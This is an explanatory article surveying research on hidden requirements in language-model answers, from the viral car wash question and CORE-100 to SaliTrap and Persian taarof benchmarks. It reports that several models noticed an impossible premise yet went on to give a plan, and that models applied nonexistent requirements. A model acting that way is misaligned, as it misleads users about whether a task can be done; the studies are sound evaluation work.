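On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user who posts as Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. The post drew 943 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, according to Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. Nine days after the post, Mynavi News covered the question in Japan in *「50ｍ先の洗車場、歩くべきか、運転すべきか」* (2026).

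Kévin has to drive, because the car must be at the car wash. This is a hidden requirement, a condition that is not stated in a question but that any useful answer must satisfy. Kévin does mention that the distance is short, and the web has plenty of advice to walk short distances. People have much less reason to write that a car has to be present while someone washes it, which is an example of reporting bias.

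A model could make this mistake because it does not know that the car has to be at the car wash, or because it knows this and does not use it. Jo's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 points to the second explanation. Without special instructions, the model recommended walking in all 20 trials. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo acknowledges that this question is leading, so a neutral "Are you sure?" might have worked less well. But even a leading question could help only if the model already knew that the car had to be there.

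### Fifty-three models

Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, put Kévin's question to 53 of them. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. Felix Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models chose to drive when Opper asked once. When Opper asked ten more times, only five chose to drive every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 models gave both answers, and 33 chose walking all ten times. Of the 530 answers, 106 (20%) were right.

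Some of the five may be less reliable than they look, because a model that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of giving ten right answers in a row. Their success is also hard to explain by general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and inexpensive model, was right every time, while the much stronger GPT-5.2 never was. A model that favoured driving for any trip would also score ten out of ten, and that bias cannot be detected from a single question.

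The wrong answers gave similar reasons: 50 metres is a short distance, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. Perplexity's Sonar models sometimes gave the right answer for a strange reason. They argued that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so driving 50 metres pollutes less. In the repeated test, one of them made the same argument every time but concluded that the user should walk.

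A few models' answers mentioned the requirement but were still wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, even though the car would still be at home. Jo found the same pattern in about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's failures.

Usually there was no such sign. A user can sometimes detect an unreliable answer by asking again and seeing whether the answer changes. That would have worked for the 15 models that gave both answers, but 33 models recommended walking all ten times, so asking them again would have reassured users about a wrong answer.

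### How people answer

Many people responded to the test by saying that humans would fail it too. Opper therefore had Rapidata, a company that collects quick judgements from large numbers of people, put the same question and the same two answers to about 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, about as often as people were.

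In a sample of this size, chance could move the result by only about one percentage point in either direction. Careless answers are a bigger problem. Someone who picks an answer without reading the question has an even chance of picking "drive". If a share g of respondents did this, and a share q of the others chose to drive, the survey would record a share of

(1 − g)q + g/2.

If everyone who read the question chose to drive, 57% of respondents would have had to answer at random to bring the overall share choosing to drive down to 71.5%, which seems too many. If 20% answered at random, 77% of those who read the question chose to drive. Carelessness probably made people look worse than they are, but the short distance must also have misled many who read the question.

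The forced choice also meant that people who found the question odd, or thought the answer depended on something, could not say so and had to pick "walk" or "drive". The 71.5% is therefore best understood as the result of a quick reaction. Wunderlich describes the respondents as having two buttons and no time to think, whereas the models had to give reasons.

### Whether the question is ambiguous

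Defenders of the models blamed the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The car could already be at the car wash, or the owner might want to go there first to check the queue. The objection is reasonable, because people normally ask questions when they don't know the answer, and someone whose dirty car is outside the house has no reason to ask this one. A cooperative listener might therefore look for circumstances in which someone would need to ask, and walking makes sense in some of them.

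But the models' answers don't seem to account for such circumstances. They hardly ever mention that the car might already be at the car wash, and they recommend walking because it saves fuel. Kévin also offered driving as an option, which suggests that the car was with him.

Jo tested the objection more directly by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that an imaginary user named Sarah was at home and her 2022 Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. This removed the main ambiguity, but the model recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials. Without this information it was never right, so ambiguity may account for some of the wrong answers, but it can't account for most of them.

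Some commenters thought a model should ask what the user wants to do at the car wash. Two IBM scientists, Chris Hay and Marina Danilevsky, told IBM that people would soon get annoyed with a chatbot that kept asking such questions. A model could avoid asking by stating its assumption, for example by recommending driving unless the car is already there.

### How distance and the requirement combine

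Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly the distance and the hidden requirement each affect a model's choice. They used seven models that anyone can download and run, so they could read off the probability of every possible next token. After each question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two answers that could follow. Their score is the log-odds of walking against driving:

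s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. Each extra point multiplies the ratio of the probability of "walk" to that of "drive" by about 2.7, so at s = 2.2, "walk" is nine times as likely as "drive".

Li and colleagues asked about walking or driving to a car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and to a coffee shop at the same distances as a control. The right answer depends on the distance only for the coffee shop. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would make the same choice at every distance to the car wash, and its score would be below zero at all 14.

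| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m away | Score for car wash, 10 m away | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
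| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The last two columns give the shortest tested distance at which the model preferred driving. Every model's score was lower for washing the car than for buying coffee, so the purpose of the trip did affect the answer. But the car wash score still fell as the distance grew, much as the coffee score did. Qwen3-32B preferred to walk to a car wash 1 kilometre away but to drive to one 2 kilometres away, although the reason for taking the car is the same at both distances.

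The requirement lowered the scores by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 points, depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that it shifts the curve but does not determine the choice. In effect, the models add up reasons for and against walking, and the need to have the car there is only one of them. At short distances, six of the seven models favored walking too strongly for that need to change their choice.

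GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, so its answers were always right. But its score also fell with distance, and it only just preferred walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away. It was right about the car wash because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. If it had been tested only on the original question, it would have seemed to understand the requirement.

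The curves for coffee and the car wash correlate closely, with coefficients from 0.80 to 0.97, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because any two steadily falling curves will correlate. The better evidence is that the car wash curve falls at all, and that six models switch from walking to driving as the distance grows. The shift is only roughly constant. For Qwen3-8B, it is 8.8 points at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over all distances.

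A more serious limitation of the method is that the models had to answer without writing any reasoning first. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which it would be unlikely to recommend after reasoning. But reasoning does not always help, since GPT-OSS-120B, which did best in this experiment, chose driving in only one of Opper's ten runs. The scores measure a model's immediate preference, and its answer after reasoning can be better or worse.

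With the car wash 100 metres away, Qwen3-4B had an average score of +13.8, which makes "walk" about a million times as likely as "drive". A program that checked these probabilities for uncertainty would not have flagged the answer.

### The same question without the requirement

Someone who wants to buy a gift card from a car wash 50 metres away can walk. A model that takes the purpose of the trip into account will change its answer accordingly, while one that has merely learned to recommend driving will not. Li and colleagues therefore argue that tests of hidden requirements should include both questions where the requirement applies and similar ones where it does not.

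They did this in CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios. Each comes in a version with a hidden requirement and a version without it, and the two are nearly identical. In one pair, the only difference is that a couch becomes a lamp, which is light enough to carry. The model chooses between two actions, one that satisfies the requirement and one that looks more convenient. Let pA be the probability that it chooses the first of these actions when the requirement is active, and pR the probability that it chooses the same action when the requirement has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

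S = pA − pR.

A perfect model has pA = 1 and pR = 0, so S = 1. A model that always chooses the cautious action has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so S = 0, although it would get full marks on an ordinary test.

Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied the requirement in every trial where it applied, so its pA was 1.00. It also chose the cautious action in 18% of trials where the requirement did not apply, so its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. Its accuracy over both versions was 91%, the average of 100% and 82%. An ordinary test would have given a score of 100%, because it would have included only the trials where the requirement applied, and the model made all its mistakes in the others.

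| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | pA when something must be at the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| *Human raters* | *0.96* | *0.10* | *0.867* | |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
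| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |

All ten models applied a requirement that didn't exist more often than they missed a real one. Counting only the questions with a requirement therefore made every model look better than it was and changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on those questions but fourth in selectivity.

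DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to score higher than the human raters, but the margin was so small that it is best called a tie. Its selectivity could plausibly be between 0.82 and 0.92. The human score is also too high, because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed, then calculated the score from the same ratings. Other people would probably disagree more.

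The raters chose the right action in 96.5% of their ratings when there was a requirement, far more often than the people in Opper's survey. Part of the difference comes from this selection. The raters were also trained, were paid $35 an hour, and could answer "both", "depends" or "neither". People who take their time seem to make this kind of mistake much less often than people who answer quickly.

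The selection removed 41 of 141 candidate scenarios, including the car wash scenario itself, which failed even after a rewrite. Li and colleagues do not say why. The raters may have disagreed about the familiar question, about its counterpart without the requirement, or about whether the wording sounded natural.

The last column of the table covers the 16 scenarios most like the car wash, in which an object has to be at the destination. These were by far the hardest. Averaged over the ten models, pA was 0.73 on these scenarios and at least 0.92 on every other type, such as a shop that does not offer the service or a tool that cannot do the job. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

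A larger test by the same researchers, with 500 prompts and 14 models, gave a similar result. Accuracy was 61.5% when the task required an object to be at the destination, compared with 82% to 93% for other requirements. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy also rose from 70% to 84% as the misleading detail made the wrong option less tempting, for instance when the car wash was farther away.

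Li and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that the leading models have not solved the car wash problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time on the 16 scenarios, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time. However, these four models still applied requirements where there were none.

A model that grades answers can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a note on the requirement that each scenario was designed to test, then had it grade answers. On versions of the scenarios without that requirement, it marked 95 of 96 right answers as wrong. Without the note, it graded all 96 correctly.

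### Models that notice the problem and go ahead

One of the two answers to the car wash question works, but *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on requests that no plan can satisfy. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 such requests, written in Chinese. In one, workers have to carry 300 kilograms of sand by hand in a funnel that is open at the bottom. The user gives the distance, the walking speed and the cost of each trip, and asks how many trips the workers will need. In another, a customer wants to pay at a supermarket with tokens from an amusement park. The requests contain six numbers on average, all of which make it tempting to calculate an answer.

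An answer passes only if it points out the problem and declines to work out a plan. Of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight scored below 30%.

These numbers don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues chose items that made models fail. Four models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) took turns trying the candidate items. If a model solved an item, the process disguised the problem better and tested it again. If a model failed, the item could go into the benchmark. All four were also among the 12 models tested later, so those four scored lower than they would have on items chosen without them. Wu and colleagues report no human scores, and a hurried reader might well also start calculating the trips with the funnel.

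The more informative result is how often models detected the problem early but gave a plan anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of the cases in which it detected something wrong, and Kimi K2 in 81.8%. These percentages leave out cases in which the model detected the problem and declined, so they overstate compliance. The table includes those cases and counts only answers that raised the problem early.

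| Model | Declined | Noticed early but complied | Share of early noticers that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 45% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 70% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 73% |

Even on this count, five of the seven models in the table complied in at least 45% of the cases where they had noticed the problem early. On BullshitBench, GPT-5.4 similarly questioned a premise while reasoning, then tried to solve the problem anyway.

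DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100, where one of the two offered actions is always right, but it declined only 14.4% of the requests in SaliTrap, where the model has to turn down the whole task. A model can be good at choosing between options and still often fail to tell a user that none will work.

Wu and colleagues then checked whether the models had the relevant knowledge. They took the requests that four models had noticed and complied with, and removed everything except the impossible idea. For the sand, they asked only whether someone can carry it in an open funnel, without mentioning distances or costs. The models now rejected the idea in 90% to 97% of cases. When Wu and colleagues kept the full request but added a hint that something in it might be impossible, GLM-5.1 declined 98.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 60.1%.

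They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge that the models have. That is convincing for these cases, but in all of them the model had already mentioned the problem, so it was bound to have most of the knowledge. The experiment did not cover failures in which a model never mentioned the problem. As in BullshitBench, none of the questions was sound, so a model that rejected every question would not have stood out.

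CORE-100 provides some evidence about requirements that a model misses completely. Li and colleagues added a clause to each scenario that stated the requirement without giving the answer, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. To control for the extra words, they also tried a clause of the same length about an irrelevant detail, the colour of the couch's cover. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 97% with the requirement stated, 16 points higher than with the irrelevant clause. The model could use the requirement when it was stated, but often did not take it into account otherwise.

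### Prompts that make a model state the goal

If a model has the knowledge but does not use it, the right instructions might be enough to fix the mistake. Jo tried STAR, a template job candidates use to structure interview answers by giving the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Jo tested different combinations of instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking about a car wash 100 metres away 20 times with each combination.

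| Instructions | Chose to drive |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0% |
| Role and facts about Sarah and her car | 30% |
| Role and STAR | 85% |
| Role, STAR and facts | 95% |
| Role, STAR, facts and further background | 100% |

The template contains no information about cars, yet it helped more than telling the model that the car was in the driveway. According to Jo, this is because the template makes the model write down the task before the answer. In all 17 successful trials with the role and STAR alone, the model had written a task mainly about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three failures the task was about the person. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, "drive" becomes a much more likely continuation.

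The improvement did not carry over to a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes an interview-coaching program whose instructions had grown to more than 60 lines, including STAR and rules about style, length and exact numbers. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose driving in all 100 trials with the short prompt, but with the long one it did so in none of 20 trials for one imaginary job candidate and in 6 of 20 for another.

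Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for making the model answer before it reasoned. In one test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, concluded that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

That example came from a separate test and does not fit the main results well. In the 20 trials that all failed, the model never mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, before or after its answer. The long prompt therefore did more than reverse the order of answer and reasoning. It also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words and told the model to play a candidate in a job interview, and either of these could have kept the requirement from coming up. The experiment can't separate these causes because Jo changed all the instructions at once, and it covers only one question and one family of models.

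The STAR results do not show whether the model reasons better or just recommends driving more often. Nobody has tested it with the same template on a question where walking makes sense, such as going to the car wash for a gift card. Li and colleagues did run this check on three similar instructions: to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, and to break the goal into steps. They tested each instruction on four models. Of the 12 comparisons, only one showed a reliable gain in selectivity, an increase of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps.

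GPT-5.4's results show why the gains shrink. Listing the necessary conditions raised its pA by 0.004 and its pR by 0.049, so its selectivity fell by about 0.04. A search for necessary conditions can also turn up conditions that aren't necessary. The effect was much larger with a fourth instruction, to imagine that the main object or place in the question was unavailable. This left DeepSeek R1's pA almost unchanged but raised its pR by 0.31, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. The instruction would have seemed harmless on a test made up only of questions with a hidden requirement.

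These results do not refute Jo's. On CORE-100 the four models were already right 87% to 100% of the time when there was a requirement, so no instruction could have raised pA by 85 points. The test also included neither Sonnet 4.5 nor the STAR instruction. In the earlier test with 500 prompts, listing conditions did help GPT-5.4, both with and without a requirement. Li and colleagues cannot say which difference between the two tests explains why their results disagree.

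The same doubt applies to the instructions that Wu and colleagues tried on SaliTrap. Telling the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions were adequate raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. But every request in SaliTrap is flawed, so it can't measure how often the same instruction makes a model object to a workable plan, such as moving the sand in buckets.

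### Familiar puzzles and the newest models

Models also ignore the wording of a question when it resembles one they have seen many times. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial by changing a few words or numbers. One puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both take on the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot, and proving it takes some mathematics. With 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, as in the changed version, they obviously can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

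All ten models did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the original puzzles but only 19.6% of the easy ones, while the more advanced o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. The models often reused reasoning from the original puzzles. OpenAI's o1 got the right answer about the chameleons, but it used the argument from the original and never mentioned that the chameleons could simply pair up.

Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with the same logic in a new setting, for example by turning the chameleons into fans of three football clubs. Every model they tested did better on the rewritten versions, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. The models could therefore do at least some of the reasoning, but the familiar wording kept them from doing it. These models are now out of date, but the experiment is still a good way to tell whether a model lacks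 knowledge or fails to use it.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on a wider range of trick questions, 100 in all. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did best, with 80.3%, and GPT-4o got 39.7%. Questions like the one about the car wash were among the hardest, and the models averaged 40% on them. In one, the user has to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Extended reasoning added only about three points overall and lowered the scores in some categories.

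Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but did not formally test them on people. One question is whether someone whose internet connection is down should search online for help or phone the provider. The expected answer is to phone, although many people would search using mobile data. Without human answers, it is hard to know how many of the models' mistakes are answers that many people would also give.

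The car wash question has become a familiar puzzle since February. Danilevsky told IBM that it no longer works as a test because models have learned the answer from the web. In a later poll by Opper, one model justified driving by citing the test and naming models that pass it. But learning the answer to one question does not guarantee that a model will answer similar ones correctly. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* gave four models a reworded version in which the car wash was five minutes away. GPT-5.4 recommended walking for the exercise, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended taking the car.

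A model that has memorised "drive" could make the opposite mistake and recommend driving 50 metres to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues point out that the question's fame may have raised the models' pA, and that comparing both versions partly corrects for this. They tested their models in July 2026, so their results do not cover GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. The newest models in SaliTrap date from April. Google DeepMind's exam covers models from the autumn, but it has few common-sense prompts and doesn't measure how often a model applies a requirement that doesn't exist.

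## Persian ritual politeness: offers that should first be refused

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." A foreign visitor might thank the driver and get out, but an Iranian would insist on paying, because the offer is a courtesy and the driver expects the fare. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses this scene to introduce taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness. People who follow it decline offers before accepting them, play down compliments, and press others to take the better seat or go through the door first.

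The visitor's thanks would be a good reply if the driver meant the offer. Iranians notice the mistake at once because the visitor takes the offer literally and leaves the driver unpaid. The right reply also depends on how many times the offer has been made. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes the rule for meals, where a guest refuses food twice and accepts it the third time.

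Refusing every offer would not work either. If an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, declining can seem disrespectful.

### The role-plays in TaarofBench

Sadr and colleagues built TaarofBench, a set of 450 short role-plays. Each specifies the place, the user's role, the model's role, some background, the user's line, and the reply that Persian custom calls for. The model receives everything except that reply and writes the next line. In one scene, the model plays an employee in an Iranian office whose boss gets up to pour coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first.

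The researchers collected 30 kinds of taarof from 15 academic and cultural sources, wrote 150 scenes by hand, and had GPT-4 write two variations on each. Five native Persian speakers reviewed the results. About 70% of the scenes call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place.

GPT-4 also graded the replies. Given the scene and a written description of the expected behaviour, it answered yes or no to whether each reply met the description, so it did not need to know taarof. It agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample of 50 replies. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 84% and 98%, but even 84% agreement could not account for the gaps the test found.

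Each scene ends after one reply, so the test leaves out much of the ritual. A model that declines the coffee passes, whether or not it would accept when the boss offers again.

### Scores like those of outsiders

The five models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people responded to 30 of the scenes. Eleven were native Persian speakers, eleven were heritage speakers (who typically learn a language from their family in another country), and eleven were not Iranian.

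| Group | Correct where taarof belongs | Correct where it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% | 0.73 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% | 0.47 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% | 0.24 |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% | 0.10–0.35 |

The last column is selectivity, the measure from the car wash experiments, which here equals the sum of the two accuracies minus one. The models' high scores on the scenes without taarof are weak evidence that they can tell the two kinds of scene apart, because the models tend to accept politely in both kinds, and polite acceptance is often the right reply when there is no taarof.

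The models score about as well as the average non-Iranian but far worse than native speakers, so there is no single human score to compare them with. If the human participants had all been non-Iranians, the models would have appeared to reach human level. Even native speakers missed almost one scene in five, so Iranians probably disagree about some of the expectations.

Similar scores can also have different causes. Some non-Iranians were following their own manners. One of them played a guest who had already declined chocolate several times. When told "I won't take no for an answer," this participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" The participant took the insistence as aggression, but an Iranian would take it as hospitality and, by Persian custom, should now accept a piece.

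Some of the models' correct replies had little to do with taarof. In 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in gender, GPT-4o was right 43.6% of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 46.4% and 32.7%. In one scene, GPT-4o insisted on paying a restaurant bill and explained that men customarily pay. Insisting was right, but women are expected to insist too, and the prompt did not specify the model's gender. Several non-Iranians gave the same reason. The models' scores would be even lower if such replies did not count as correct.

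### Courtesy that hides the mistake

A wrong reply usually still sounds polite. Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that rates the politeness of text. It rated 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met the Persian expectation. At least 42.8% of the replies were therefore polite but wrong.

Polite Guard rates wording, and English politeness depends heavily on phrases such as "thank you so much". Taarof depends on whether the speaker accepts, refuses or insists. When a colleague offered to share lunch, Llama 3 answered, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." The reply is warm and grateful, but it skips the refusal that should come first. People who have never lived with taarof would not notice the mistake, so a company that checked its chatbot's manners with a program like Polite Guard, or with raters from other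 countries, would see good scores even though its Iranian customers were unhappy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, uses taarof to warn that a high score on a Western politeness scale does not establish that a model behaves appropriately.

Post-training may make this mistake more likely, because raters will easily like a gracious acceptance of a kind offer.

### The same scenes in Persian

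When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenes into Persian, the models scored higher on those that called for taarof. DeepSeek V3 rose 32 points, from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2. The two small models improved less, Llama 3 by 12.8 points and Dorna by 11.0.

Translating a prompt into Persian adds no information about Iranian customs, so the larger models must already have had much of the necessary knowledge when they failed in English. They probably did better in Persian because people who practise taarof wrote most of the Persian text in the training data, which makes a refusal a likely continuation after an offer. In English text, thanks usually follow an offer.

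Telling the models in English that the scene took place in Iran had much less effect. When Sadr and colleagues removed the words "in Iran", the scores of the three larger models hardly changed, while Llama 3's fell by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5. The larger models had apparently learned more about Persian manners but made almost no use of the one phrase in the English prompt that showed those manners applied.

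These gains were measured only in scenes where taarof is expected, so some of the improvement could come from a general tendency to refuse things in Persian. Every model also stayed below the native speakers' 81.8%, so knowledge was still missing or unused in many cases.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) suggests that the models did badly because most of their training data was in other languages. This explanation fits the small models better than the large ones. The large models applied taarof almost twice as often when someone addressed them in Persian, so they had evidently learned enough Persian to do so.

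More Persian in training has not reliably helped, either. Dorna, a Persian-trained version of Llama, scored 40.7% on the English scenes that called for taarof, about the same as the Llama model it came from. DivanBench, a test of Persian customs and superstitions by Sakhaeirad and colleagues, describes someone's behaviour and asks whether it follows tradition. For example, a family might stand up for an elderly aunt or stay seated. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 63% of the correct behaviours and 73% of the violations. Its Persian-trained version, Dorna2, recognised 91% of the correct behaviours but only 30% of the violations.

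The average of the two accuracies fell from 68% to 60.5%, so the extra training mostly made the model more likely to answer yes. Sakhaeirad and colleagues think this is because Persian texts usually mention traditions approvingly. Writers describe the family that stood up but have little reason to mention one that stayed seated.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Sadr and colleagues also tried to teach Llama 3 taarof. They held back 105 scenes for testing and kept all variations of a scene together, either in the training set or in the test set. The simplest method put twelve worked examples in the prompt, one for each topic, such as gifts, compliments and payment. In the second, supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on appropriate replies. In the third, direct preference optimization, they trained it on pairs of replies to make the appropriate one more likely and the inappropriate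 one less likely.

| Method | Correct on test scenes that call for taarof |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 37.2% |
| Twelve examples in the prompt | 57.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% |
| Direct preference optimization | 79.5% |

Sadr and colleagues take the effect of the twelve examples as a sign that the model had latent knowledge of taarof. But the examples also show the model what to do. Even someone who knew nothing about Iran would do better after reading twelve scenes in which people decline things. The Persian translation is better evidence of latent knowledge because it contained no such hints.

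Supervised fine-tuning raised the score on the training scenes to 93.5%, but the score on new scenes was only 59.0%, so the model had largely memorised the training scenes. Training on pairs generalised to new scenes much better. Accuracy on scenes without taarof rose from 63.0% to 70.4%, so this training did not simply teach the model to refuse everything. But the test set had only 27 of those scenes, and the rise amounts to two more correct replies.

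The 79.5% may also overstate what the model learned. GPT-4 wrote some of the good and bad replies for training and then graded the results, checking only whether a reply met the stated expectation. In one scene, a friend offers to pay for popcorn at a cinema. The trained model insisted on paying, as it should, but told the friend, "You're a guest in our home." GPT-4 passed the reply despite this mistake about the setting.

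Nobody seems to have published a retest of TaarofBench on newer models. DivanBench is more recent, but it covers only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The best evidence about the leading models of 2025 and 2026 comes from broader studies of social norms, and in some of these the models appear far more capable.

### Models that predict norms better than people do

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. A sample of 555 Americans had each rated how appropriate 50 of the scenarios were, from 0 to 9. The models had to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

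GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and all 555 participants were further than that from the group's average. People could answer only in whole numbers, so Strimling and colleagues also rounded the models' estimates. After rounding, GPT-4.5 was more accurate than 99.6% of the participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro than 98.7%, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

The comparison favoured the models in one respect, because they estimated what Americans think on average while the participants gave their own views. A person who sees nothing wrong with cursing in a bar counts as inaccurate, even if she knows that others disapprove. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, by the same researchers, corrected for this by asking 320 people to estimate American norms instead, and six models still clearly beat the average person.

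The models made some odd errors, and often the same ones. People rated reading in church 6.43 out of 9, but GPT-4.5 rated it 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 was even further off. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models were rating reading as a private pastime during a service.

These results are evidence that text can teach a model unwritten rules, but they concern the United States, whose customs English-language text covers best. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) extended the method to 90 societies, using more than 25,000 people's ratings of 150 scenarios. It tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

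All four models made societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies approved of a behaviour more. For the average scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-5 did fairly well on kissing, with a correlation of 0.62, but hardly better than chance on talking, with 0.07. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, because people write much more about where couples may kiss in public than about where it is normal to talk.

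When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave estimates closest to their estimates for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second-closest match. This resembles the replies to the taxi driver, except that those prompts named Iran.

Prompts in the local language also raised the correlations, by 0.04 to 0.12, but this was a much smaller gain than Persian produced on TaarofBench. Language is also too coarse a cue for some differences. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between their answers in either English or Arabic. The survey samples were mostly students, not representative of whole countries, but GPT-5 did no better when asked about students specifically. Eriksson and colleagues cannot say whether the models lack the information or the prompts fail to bring it out.

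### From predicting a norm to following it

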